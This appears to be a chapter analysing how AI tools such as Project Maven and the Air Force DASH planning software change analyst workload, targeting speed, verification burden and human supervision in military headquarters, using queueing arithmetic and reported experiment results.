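Unlike air defence, where the main shortage is time, the examination of drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages is limited mainly by the number of analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and that some of it was never reviewed. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working only on Maxar's images.

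Images cannot improve a decision if nobody opens them, and sorting them can delay it. In *Easy Decisions Made Hard*, a thesis written at the Canadian Forces College, Major Holliday (2013) argued that the mass of information reaching American commanders had slowed their decisions, and that they should rely more on trained intuition. That may help commanders who recognise a familiar situation, but they cannot know by intuition what an unopened image shows.

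Cummings and colleagues use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how overload affects people. A relief valve stuck open, the reactor lost coolant, and hundreds of alarms went off within a short time. The operators settled on several wrong explanations and ignored readings that did not fit them. No instrument showed the two things they most needed to know, which were that the valve was open and how much coolant the core held. More alarms of the same kind would only have given the operators more to ignore.

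### How a backlog grows

The load on each analyst is the arrival rate times the handling time, divided by the number of analysts. At the radar post, 600 alerts an hour at 30 seconds each give five analysts a load of exactly 1. If the alerts double to 1,200 an hour and the command adds one analyst, the six analysts clear 720 an hour and the backlog grows by 480 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 3,840 alerts are waiting. If the analysts take the oldest first, an alert that arrives at the end of the shift waits five hours and twenty minutes. If they take the newest first, they see new alerts promptly but never open 40 percent of the total.

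A load a little below 1 causes trouble too, because alerts arrive in bursts. For a single analyst, with alerts arriving at random and some taking much longer than others, the average wait is roughly the handling time multiplied by

load / (1 − load).

With a 30-second handling time, the wait is 30 seconds at a load of 0.5, two minutes at 0.8 and nine and a half minutes at 0.95. A headquarters that keeps every analyst constantly busy will therefore have long queues, even if its staff is large enough on average.

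### Four ways to reduce the load

A command with six analysts and 1,200 alerts an hour can bring the load down to 1 in several ways.

| Remedy | Smallest change that works | What the command loses |
|---|---|---|
| More analysts | 10 instead of 6 | Money, training time and people for other jobs |
| Fewer alerts | Sensors report 720 an hour | Coverage of some areas, or of faint signs |
| Faster handling | 18 seconds instead of 30 | Checks, unless the saving comes from routine steps |
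| Automatic filtering | Software drops 40 percent | Real events that the software wrongly drops |

Hiring more analysts is enough to keep up with the data from a radar post, but not with Maxar's satellite images. Adding people also does not guarantee that someone will notice what is important in the data. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes five people staring at drone video all day and still missing a lot.

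Faster handling sacrifices the least analysis when analysts spend most of their time on other tasks. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that his staff once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software halved the gathering time, they could handle nearly twice as many cases without spending less time analysing each one. Cutting the analysis instead would save at most 3 percent of their time and would remove the only part of the work that needs an expert.

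Centres that defend computer networks have the same problem with security alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveyed 119 records on filtering, triage and related remedies, and concluded that the algorithms had advanced faster than the evidence that they work in practice.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a simple model of how human review affects automated attack detection. Without review, the system detects 98.4 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 14.3 percent of harmless cases. When analysts have time to review only 12 percent of alerts, the share of harmless cases that lead to action falls slightly, to 12.6 percent. When they review every alert, that share falls to 0.7 percent, but detection drops to 88.5 percent because analysts in the model recognise only 90 percent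 of the real attacks they review.

These numbers follow from the accuracy assumed for analysts in the model, so they illustrate a trade-off but do not measure it. They also depend on what happens to alerts that nobody has time to review. In the model, these alerts trigger action without review, which may be tolerable if the action is to disconnect a computer. A headquarters that selects targets would have to hold every unreviewed alert, so a shortage of analysts would cause missed targets.

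### Project Maven and computer vision

Project Maven began as an attempt to filter drone video automatically. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project, that a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a particular object came into view. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was impressed and formally approved the project in April 2017.

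Project Maven's public purpose was to sort through thousands of hours of video. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, reports that Cukor and his backers also intended from the outset to use AI for targeting. The project therefore started with gathering and analysing, the first two of the four stages, but its founders already had the later stages in mind.

The underlying technique is computer vision. Developers collect images in which people have marked and named the objects, then adjust a model until its marks match the human ones. Given a new image, the model draws boxes around what it finds and gives each box a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.7". Operators choose a threshold and see only the boxes that score above it. With a lower threshold, they see more of the real trucks but also more rocks and sheds labelled as trucks.

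The early models processed each video frame separately. A truck could score 0.71 in one frame and 0.69 in the next, so with a threshold of 0.7 the box around it would blink on and off. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this flickering distracted the analysts who first tried Maven in Somalia. The software also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

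Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark detections with an outlined box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide whether a person was carrying a weapon. Later, during a live raid, the algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, though Kraus notes that more than half of its detections were wrong at the time.

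Another early result sounds much better. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Maven deployed an algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 for video from small ScanEagle drones, and a week later it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Different places and cameras may explain the gap, but the same software can also produce both figures. If 100 vehicles appear in a video and the software draws 170 boxes, 80 of them around vehicles, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but more than half of its boxes are wrong. Anyone deciding how many analysts the next step needs should have both figures, because the wrong boxes take up analysts' time.

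According to Modern War Institute (2026), algorithms can identify objects or patterns at a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately, and they help with sorting if definable signatures exist. Tanks, which have a fairly definite shape from above, are therefore easier to sort than a militia's pickup trucks, which look like any others.

### Data fusion and ranking

Detection alone can increase analysts' workload. If a drone, a satellite and a radar each detect the same missile launcher, the analysts receive three alerts about one object. *Data fusion* software converts the alerts to a common map and clock, estimates whether they could describe the same object given its possible speed and each sensor's margin of error, and merges those that match.

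CSIS reports that by 2024, US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, drew on 179 data sources. Analysts had previously moved between separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. The Pentagon's AI chief has said that the platform replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

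Fusion can introduce errors of its own. It can merge two vehicles that are close together, or treat one doubtful sighting as three independent ones because three agencies passed on the same report. Summaries can also remove detail that people need. Cummings and colleagues describe early tests in which military personnel assigned missiles to missions using either a detailed display or a simpler graphical one. The users generally agreed that the detailed display gave them too much work, but felt that the graphical one showed too little for them to understand the problem fully.

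*Ranking* then determines what people see first. A simple method multiplies the probability that a detection is correct by the importance of the object. If a command values a launcher at 100 points and a truck at 5, a detection with a 0.3 probability of being a launcher scores 30, and one with a 0.95 probability of being a truck scores 4.75. The supposed launcher goes to the top of the list although it is probably a mistake. This is sensible if the next step is another look, but dangerous if people further along take a high rank to mean that the identification is reliable. When analysts run out of time before they reach the end of the list, the ranking also filters out the remaining detections, even though the software has not deleted them.

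SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes two uses of computer vision as mature: detecting changes by comparing new images of a wide area with a known baseline, and following vehicles, ships and launchers over time. SCSP also says that American agencies still analyse imagery mostly by hand. If so, the problem of unwatched video seen in the Afghan war persists. However, SCSP is a think tank that urges faster adoption, so it has reason to stress how ready the technology is.

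### The XVIII Airborne Corps exercises

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for units that deploy at short notice, began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. In its Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers practiced the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, ruling out unlawful ones, setting priorities, assigning weapons and firing. The exercises began with simulations and ended with soldiers firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked beside the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles.

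*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history.

The comparison is impressive but uneven, because one figure comes from an exercise and the other from a war. The count of 20 people also excludes much of the labour behind the software. At least 21 companies contributed to it, and some had engineers on site. The reduction in staff therefore shows how few people can operate such a system once others have built it and keep it running, but it does not establish a hundredfold gain in productivity.

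Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. Probasco presents this as a vision, and the exercises had not achieved it. At that rate, 20 people doing nothing else would each have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to agree on each one.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian forces. The algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. As Manson told Bateman, the team gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of armour heading for Kyiv, and had technology companies retrain the models overnight. By May the corps was often passing locations to the Ukrainians. According to Kraus, it shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

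The best-known recognition rates date from 2024. Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, a rate that fell to 30 percent in snow. Soldiers in the exercises had noticed the same weakness, and Probasco describes operators who switched off algorithms whose accuracy had declined.

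Software with these rates can still find more tanks than soldiers who lack time to review every image. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks and soldiers have time to review a tenth of the images. They will find about 8 tanks, while the software can review every image and find about 60, or 30 in snow. The software's advantage disappears if the soldiers have time to review every image, and shrinks if they must spend their day dismissing its false detections.

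Those rates are now old for a fast-moving technology, and more recent public figures mostly describe output and use. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had increased demand. The Army's V Corps used the platform as a "digital spotter" in a 2026 exercise, according to DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*. This growth suggests that commands find the software useful, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the software is or how well it now handles snow.

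### The bottleneck moves to verification

After detection, someone must confirm each possible target with another source, check how old the image is, find out what else is nearby and make sure that the object does not belong to friendly forces. If detection becomes ten times faster but these checks do not, a backlog of unchecked possible targets builds up.

Suppose that checking one target takes two hours of work and that each person works eight hours a day. A command then needs 25 people to check 100 targets a day, 250 to check 1,000, and 1,250 to check 5,000. If it has only 25 people for 5,000 targets, they can spend an average of 2.4 minutes on each.

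CSIS maintains that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Cukor's estimate gives some support to this, because software that gathers data automatically leaves the analysis unchanged. But if analysis used to take 3 percent of the time, eliminating all of the gathering would make the same staff at most 33 times faster. Going from 100 targets a day to 5,000 is a 50-fold increase, so either the staff has grown or people spend at least a third less time analyzing each target. Cukor's percentages were a rough recollection, and the number of users has certainly grown, but the time saved on gathering probably cannot explain the whole increase by itself.

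GZERO Media (2026) summarises Manson's view that commanders still make the final call, but the process beneath it moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. In research from 2023 and 2024, she found that the system's developers counted six points in the decision cycle where people had been involved. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and people were becoming supervisors at a fourth. One officer quoted by Kraus described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

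An officer's quick acceptance may be correct, since an expert can recognise a tank at a glance. But the officer's check is useful only if he or she would have noticed a mistake, and researchers have seldom tested this. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for analysts, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible use. In the one directly relevant study it found, ten expert reviewers judged deceptive reports about cyber threats to be genuine as often as authentic ones. A study of ten reviewers in another field is weak evidence about targeting, but a command that relies on human checks has no stronger evidence that they work.

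### High volume with and without time

The load formula uses averages, which are good enough when alerts can wait. Suppose the radar post's six analysts receive 1,200 alerts an hour for four hours and 200 an hour for the rest of the day. The backlog reaches 1,920, then shrinks by 520 an hour and is gone in under four hours. No alert waits longer than two hours and forty minutes. If the alerts concern new buildings at a missile factory, these delays do no harm and the command does not need a seventh analyst.

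If each alert concerns a mobile launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, the same staff falls too far behind within a quarter of an hour. Six analysts clear 120 alerts in ten minutes, and by then the backlog has passed 120. Until it falls below 120 again, analysts who work in order will open each new alert after the launcher has left. The command has to staff for the peak, watch a smaller area or let software put the most urgent alerts first.

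When analysts have ample time, automated sorting is usually enough. The software can rank unlikely items last without deleting them, and analysts can return to them later. *Raven Sentry*, published by the US Army War College, describes a system of the same name that processed large volumes of information to predict where attacks would take place in Afghanistan. Its users could compare a forecast with other reports and warn the threatened district. A mistaken warning is usually easier to correct than a mistaken order to fire.

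When time is short, sorting by software still helps, but its mistakes are harder to correct because a target such as a mobile launcher may leave before anyone catches the error. The command may then want to automate later stages too, but it should first check whether it set the deadline itself. For example, a daily quota of targets can create urgency even when the targets are factories, which do not move.

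### Finding what the filter dropped

Analysts see a filter's false alarms but not the real events it drops, so their complaints will mostly lead to a higher threshold. The drop in false alarms will look like an improvement, though the filter may now be missing twice as many launchers.

A command can estimate how many real events its filter drops by examining a random sample of the discarded items. Suppose a filter drops 900 of the 1,200 alerts each hour, or 21,600 a day. A 1 percent sample contains 216 alerts, which one analyst can examine in under two hours. If two are real, the best estimate is that the filter drops about 200 real events a day. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700, but even the lower figure would disprove a headquarters' belief that it was missing nothing.

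When a random sample of *k* discarded alerts contains no real event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*k*, at 95 percent confidence. Finding no real event in 216 alerts is therefore consistent with up to about 300 missed events a day. To show that fewer than one discarded alert in 1,000 is real, analysts would need to check about 3,000 without finding a real event, which would take two weeks of daily samples.

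Part of the audit sample should come from all the discarded data, and part from the alerts that fell just below the threshold, where the filter's classification was least certain. Sampling only the second group could miss a camouflaged launcher, which may get a very low score because the software's training data contained nothing like it. Analysts can also work backward from a launcher that nobody had reported, searching older images of the place where it was found to see whether the filter had dropped it. Both methods require the command to keep the discarded data and to set aside analysts' time even on busy days, when there will be pressure to cancel the audit.

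The people who verify detections also need testing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors among cases that experts have verified, much as nuclear operators face simulated emergencies when they renew their qualifications. The test has to count false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. In a targeting headquarters, staff could insert images of known launchers before the filter to test the software, and images of wrongly labelled buses after it to test the reviewers. They would have to remove every planted case before it reached anyone who could order an attack.

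The paper's model covers whether reviewers can detect errors but not how long they take, so a headquarters would need to run the test at its real working pace. Reviewers who catch nine out of ten planted errors with two hours per case may catch far fewer with 2.4 minutes.

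## Automated generation of courses of action

A headquarters takes minutes or hours to plan an air strike or move aircraft away from a damaged base, so people usually have time to compare several plans and pick one. Each candidate plan, called a *course of action*, specifies which forces do what, when and with which weapons. Software can now write ten of them in seconds. In the four-stage model, this software automates part of choosing an action, usually at levels 2 to 4 of the ten-level scale, where the machine offers options and a person decides.

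### What a planning tool takes in and produces

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide planning into four steps. In mission analysis, the staff works out what its orders require and what limits apply. It then develops courses of action, tests them in a wargame, and presents them to the commander for a decision. Meanwhile, intelligence officers study the terrain and the enemy's forces and predict what the enemy will do. Park and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction can ruin the plans built on it. Software does not remove that danger, because it may generate many good responses to an attack the enemy never makes.

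Their design covers the whole process. A language model reads the operation order, and other models interpret maps and images. The design has not been built, and they note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature real systems are.

The US Air Force has disclosed more about a narrower kind of tool. In one of its experiments, the software and the human planners both received about 20 pages of briefing documents. These contained the commander's intent (a short statement of what the operation should achieve) and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, including the probability that each would defeat a given target. In another experiment, the software produced a ranked list of weapons for each target, often with reasons.

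The Air Force does not name the companies that wrote these tools, but a simple version might work as follows. With 12 aircraft, 5 types of weapon and 4 routes, there are 240 combinations, of which people would try only a handful. The software discards every combination that breaks a limit on range, fuel or timing, then ranks the rest by their listed chance of success. However, it applies only the limits somebody has entered. If nobody has entered cloud cover, an infrared-guided weapon with a listed success rate of 90 percent may rank first on a day when clouds block its sensor.

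### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The Air Force runs two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force write tools in Las Vegas alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The battle managers then use the tools in a simulated conflict.

In DASH-1, in April 2025, the software had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. Battle managers first ran a scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports the official result that average decision time with the tools fell to a seventh of the time without them. The software responded to more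 than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, at about the same error rate. Because the run with the tools came second, practice may explain part of the gain in speed.

The Air Force's DASH-2 wargame, in July 2025, covered the choice of weapon for an already identified target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. By those figures, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of options, or 400 times faster per option. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, who put the gain in speed at sixteenfold, and an airman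 who remembered the process taking about 10 minutes without the software. These figures probably describe different measurements, so a single multiple for DASH-2 means little without a description of what the Air Force timed.

The reports on accuracy also seem to conflict. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software was "on par with human performance". Claude told reporters in September that its options "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is a plan that uses an infrared weapon in cloudy weather.

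Both accounts can be true, because software can perform as well as people even if both often produce bad options. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time. If the human teams did equally well, roughly one of their three options would have been bad, compared with three of the software's ten. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, about 90 of those would be bad, so someone would have far more bad plans to find even though the error rate was the same as the human teams'.

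The software's errors can also share a cause. Ohlund said that one change to the algorithm would have raised that company's validity from about 70 to more than 90 percent, so a single flaw accounted for at least two thirds of its bad options. Software without a rule about clouds can get every infrared option wrong until a programmer changes the code, while a human team that forgets about clouds spoils up to three plans.

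Claude blamed the two-week development limit and expected later versions to take such factors into account. For the foreseeable future, though, he wanted a human in the loop to make sure the plans would work.

### DASH-3

By the third experiment, in September 2025, the software had to generate whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel worked with tools from six companies and one Air Force team. Some problems were routine for them, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, while others were unusual, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship.

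Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid.

Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years of training. They had an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately kept them under stress. The experiment used unclassified approximations of the participants' usual classified networks and data so that companies could take part without security clearance. People forgot or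 misremembered parts of the 20 pages, and Ohlund pointed out that the computer does not forget.

The best tool also had more help than the people did, because its developers had converted every spreadsheet and narrative in the briefing into a form their software could use. A headquarters could do the same before an operation, but any comparison with a human team should include the time this takes.

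Selection also skews the comparison, because it sets the 97 percent rate of the best of several tools against the 48 percent rate for people in general. The official account gives no rate for the other tools. A commander who buys one of these tools before knowing which will perform best should expect a rate below 97 percent.

DASH-3 did not settle the weather problem either. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects, such as a closed airfield. A tool could therefore score 97 percent without having to determine whether an infrared sensor would see through cloud.

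The experiment covered one of the Air Force's 13 steps for developing an executable plan. If software carried out each step with 97 percent reliability, errors were independent, and nothing was checked between steps, only about 67 percent of the finished plans would be free of error. According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The result still matters despite these objections, because people in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and a tool that retains everything in 20 new pages would help them. One participant described some of the software's proposals as "about 80% solutions" and valued them as a starting point. But DASH-3 provides little evidence that the software would outperform an experienced crew at work the crew does every week.

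### Later rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH, which Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The first tool recommends actions against a target, and the second ranks the forces and weapons that could carry out each one. The third takes the best pairings and adds the other support they need throughout the operation. For a bomber, that could mean refuelling aircraft, jamming and reconnaissance.

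Captain Adam Sochia said that a single tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, but with the tool they completed five or six in that time. This comparison is more useful than a figure for computing speed alone because it counts finished tasks. However, it is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week of practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* covered the experiment.

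Another DASH round followed in July 2026, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, published by Air Combat Command. Henley reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and gave participants ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The official account gives no figures for speed or viability. Viability would also be harder to score in such a test, because the value of a plan depends partly on how the enemy responds to it.

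### Language models in staff planning

Army headquarters plan more slowly than air battle managers and work mainly from documents, so they have experimented with language models. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool that researchers hope will cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

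Experience in the field is more mixed. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models during an exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, had his team train the models on military doctrine but found that they did not understand three-dimensional space and were poor at developing tactical courses of action, according to 何 (2026), in *美陸軍測試 AI 戰術工具 大型語言模型難掌三維空間規劃*, a Taiwanese summary of a Breaking Defense report. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, another generative system, similarly lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Even a model trained on doctrine for defending a ridge could propose placing guns where the ridge blocks their fire.

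AI did save the brigade time on paperwork. With it, the brigade could issue a warning order, which tells subordinate units to start preparing, within half an hour of receiving the division's order. AI also processed more than 25,000 reconnaissance reports over ten days of simulated fighting.

The most detailed test of language models in planning covers mission analysis, the step before anyone proposes a course of action. For *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good analysis. Some documents contradicted each other or contained unconfirmed reports, as they would in a real headquarters. Twenty models each wrote analyses of up to 3,000 words, and another model graded them. On a sample that four military planners also graded, the grading model agreed with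 the majority of the planners 78 percent of the time.

The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Across the models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated outright in a single document and 33 percent for judgments the model had to infer. The models were especially weak at identifying what information the commander would need before deciding. More reasoning time changed the scores little and sometimes lowered them.

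About six in ten failures were omissions. In one case, a document named seven partner governments, and the model cited it three times but wrote only "willing regional partners". The phrase isn't false, but a staff officer who has to arrange landing rights needs the seven names.

Planners did not write analyses of their own, so it is unknown whether a human team would have scored above or below 62 percent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that a team needs a week or more to write an analysis, so a machine's incomplete draft could still save days if people can find the gaps quickly.

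*Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report that planning teams using AI completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups and produced work of equal or better quality. The result comes from promotional material for a book by Scale AI, which sells such software, and the material does not name the organisation that ran the test. Most of the researchers behind MA-Bench also work for Scale AI, which makes their less flattering results for AI more credible.

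### The cost of checking

Suppose a battle manager needs two minutes to check one course of action. The figure is an assumption, since the published DASH results do not separate checking from other work. With the DASH-2 times, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | Producing options | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People plan three, with no separate check | 16 min | None | 16 min |
| People plan three and someone checks all three | 16 min | 6 min | 22 min |
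| Software plans ten and someone checks all ten | 8 s | 20 min | About 20 min |
| Software plans ten and someone checks three | 8 s | 6 min | About 6 min |

Checking all ten options takes longer than the human team took to plan, and the software saves time only if people check seven or fewer. At 300 options per problem, checking them all would take ten hours. The fair comparison is with 16 minutes if the human planners checked their own work thoroughly as they went, and with 22 if their plans still needed a separate check. Judging by the 48 percent in DASH-3, a separate check of human plans would often be worth the extra six minutes.

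Checking only three of the ten courses of action saves the most time, but if the battle manager takes the top three from the software's list, the ranking determines which seven go unchecked. If each option has a 70 percent chance of being valid and errors are independent, at least one of the three would be valid 97 percent of the time. The errors may not be independent, however. If the software doesn't account for clouds, all three options could rely on infrared weapons, which clouds can block. A simple remedy is to have the software propose options that differ in weapon, sensor or route, even if one of them ranks lower.

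A battle manager in a hurry can also stop at the first option that passes the check. If 70 percent of the options are valid, this takes fewer than one and a half checks on average, or just under three minutes. The danger is that a bad option will pass. If the battle manager approves every sound option but catches only 70 percent of the bad ones, about 11 percent of the approved plans will be bad.

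More accurate software reduces the share of bad plans that get approved, even if automation bias makes people worse at checking them. If 97 percent of the options are sound, only 3 percent of the approved plans will be bad when the battle manager catches none of the errors. That is a strong argument for accurate tools, provided the 97 percent still holds outside the laboratory. People who have stopped checking would be slow to notice a drop in accuracy.

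Two minutes is also optimistic for a complicated plan. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command and control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for keeping the uses of AI narrow at first, so that operators have a good sense of what the results should look like. This limits one of the software's main benefits, suggesting options that people would not have thought of. At DASH-2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he would instinctively send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, though a satellite might do it without putting a crew at risk. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Someone in his position could quickly check a plan that used the aircraft, but might need to call a space officer about one that used the satellite.

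Omissions take even longer to find, because the checker has to know what the plan should have contained. The longest set of documents in MA-Bench is 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading it once takes two hours and forty minutes.

Software can do some of the work of checking proposed courses of action. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that used language models to help wargame courses of action. A second program is most useful as a check when its data and rules differ from those of the program that proposed the plan. If neither program has information about clouds, both will approve an infrared weapon even when clouds would block its sensor.

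### When faster generation shortens the decision

If generating options takes 16 minutes of an hour-long decision, software that does it instantly still leaves 44 minutes of work. This may be why the reported gains are smaller when the measurement includes more human work. The gain was 120-fold for generating options in DASH-2, sevenfold for decisions in DASH-1, five- or sixfold for completed taskings in MASH, and 36 percent for a staff's mission analysis. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but generating options 120 times faster will not make the whole decision 120 times faster.

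Suppose a mobile missile launcher will drive off in 30 minutes and an aircraft needs 18 minutes to reach it. That leaves 12 minutes to choose a course of action. The human team takes 16 minutes, which is too long, and a battle manager who checks all ten of the software's options is also too late. A battle manager who checks only three is ready with six minutes to spare, so in this case faster generation makes the strike possible.

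The advantage disappears if another step takes too long. Ohlund points out that an Air Force battle manager lacks the authority to order a cyber or space operation and must present the options to a commander who has it. If that commander needs ten minutes to respond, the decision takes 16 minutes even with the software. Delegating that authority in advance would save more time than a faster algorithm, because generation already takes only eight seconds.

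A target such as a bridge will still be there after a 16-minute planning session and a 20-minute check. The command may want to strike it sooner, but that deadline is its own choice. Faster generation then gives planners more time for a second check or for more strikes. The battalions in Bell's brigade used AI to finish their defence plans up to 72 hours early, which 何 reports left more time for wargaming and for rehearsals on the ground. A rehearsal can also reveal that a ridge blocks a gun from firing at its target.

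## Human supervision of automated systems under time pressure

Planning staffs usually have minutes to check what software proposes, but an air defence operator may have only 15 seconds to stop a launch that a machine has already begun. In both cases, whether people can prevent a mistake depends on what they can find out in that time.

### What fits into a veto period

Suppose a screen shows an alert for an incoming missile. The times below are invented, but a careful operator would take roughly these steps.

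| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and find the object | 4 s | 4 s |
| Read its speed, height and course | 8 s | 12 s |
| Query its transponder again | 5 s | 17 s |
| Ask headquarters about friendly aircraft | 35 s | 52 s |
| Decide and press the button | 3 s | 55 s |

The operator can find the object, read the measurements and press the button in 15 seconds. But the software has already used those measurements to classify the object, so the operator will usually reach the same answer from them. Headquarters could contradict the software, but the operator has no time to call.

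A designer can save time by putting the flight schedule on the same screen as the alert. An operator who has already been following the object for ten minutes can also skip most of the steps in checking it. Psychologists call this operator's knowledge of the object *situation awareness*. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) adopts the standard definition of perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. An operator who has done all three before the alert may be able to use a 15-second veto, while one who starts from nothing probably can't.

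### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

People who run a system by hand gain situation awareness as they work, but supervisors of an automated system have to gain it by watching. People are bad at watching for long periods when nothing happens. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on and off with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he calls it unrealistic to expect such supervisors to stay vigilant for long periods. When something goes wrong, supervisors notice it later and take longer to regain control than people who have been operating the system themselves.

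*Complacency* means checking less after a long run of good results. It makes supervisors more prone to automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues divide into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

Skills also fade without practice. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, even though a warning was sounding. Kahn and colleagues attribute the crash partly to a confusing flurry of alerts, but they also describe a concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills.

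Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs of the same problem with a recent AI aid. Before four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22 percent of colonoscopies done without the software. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

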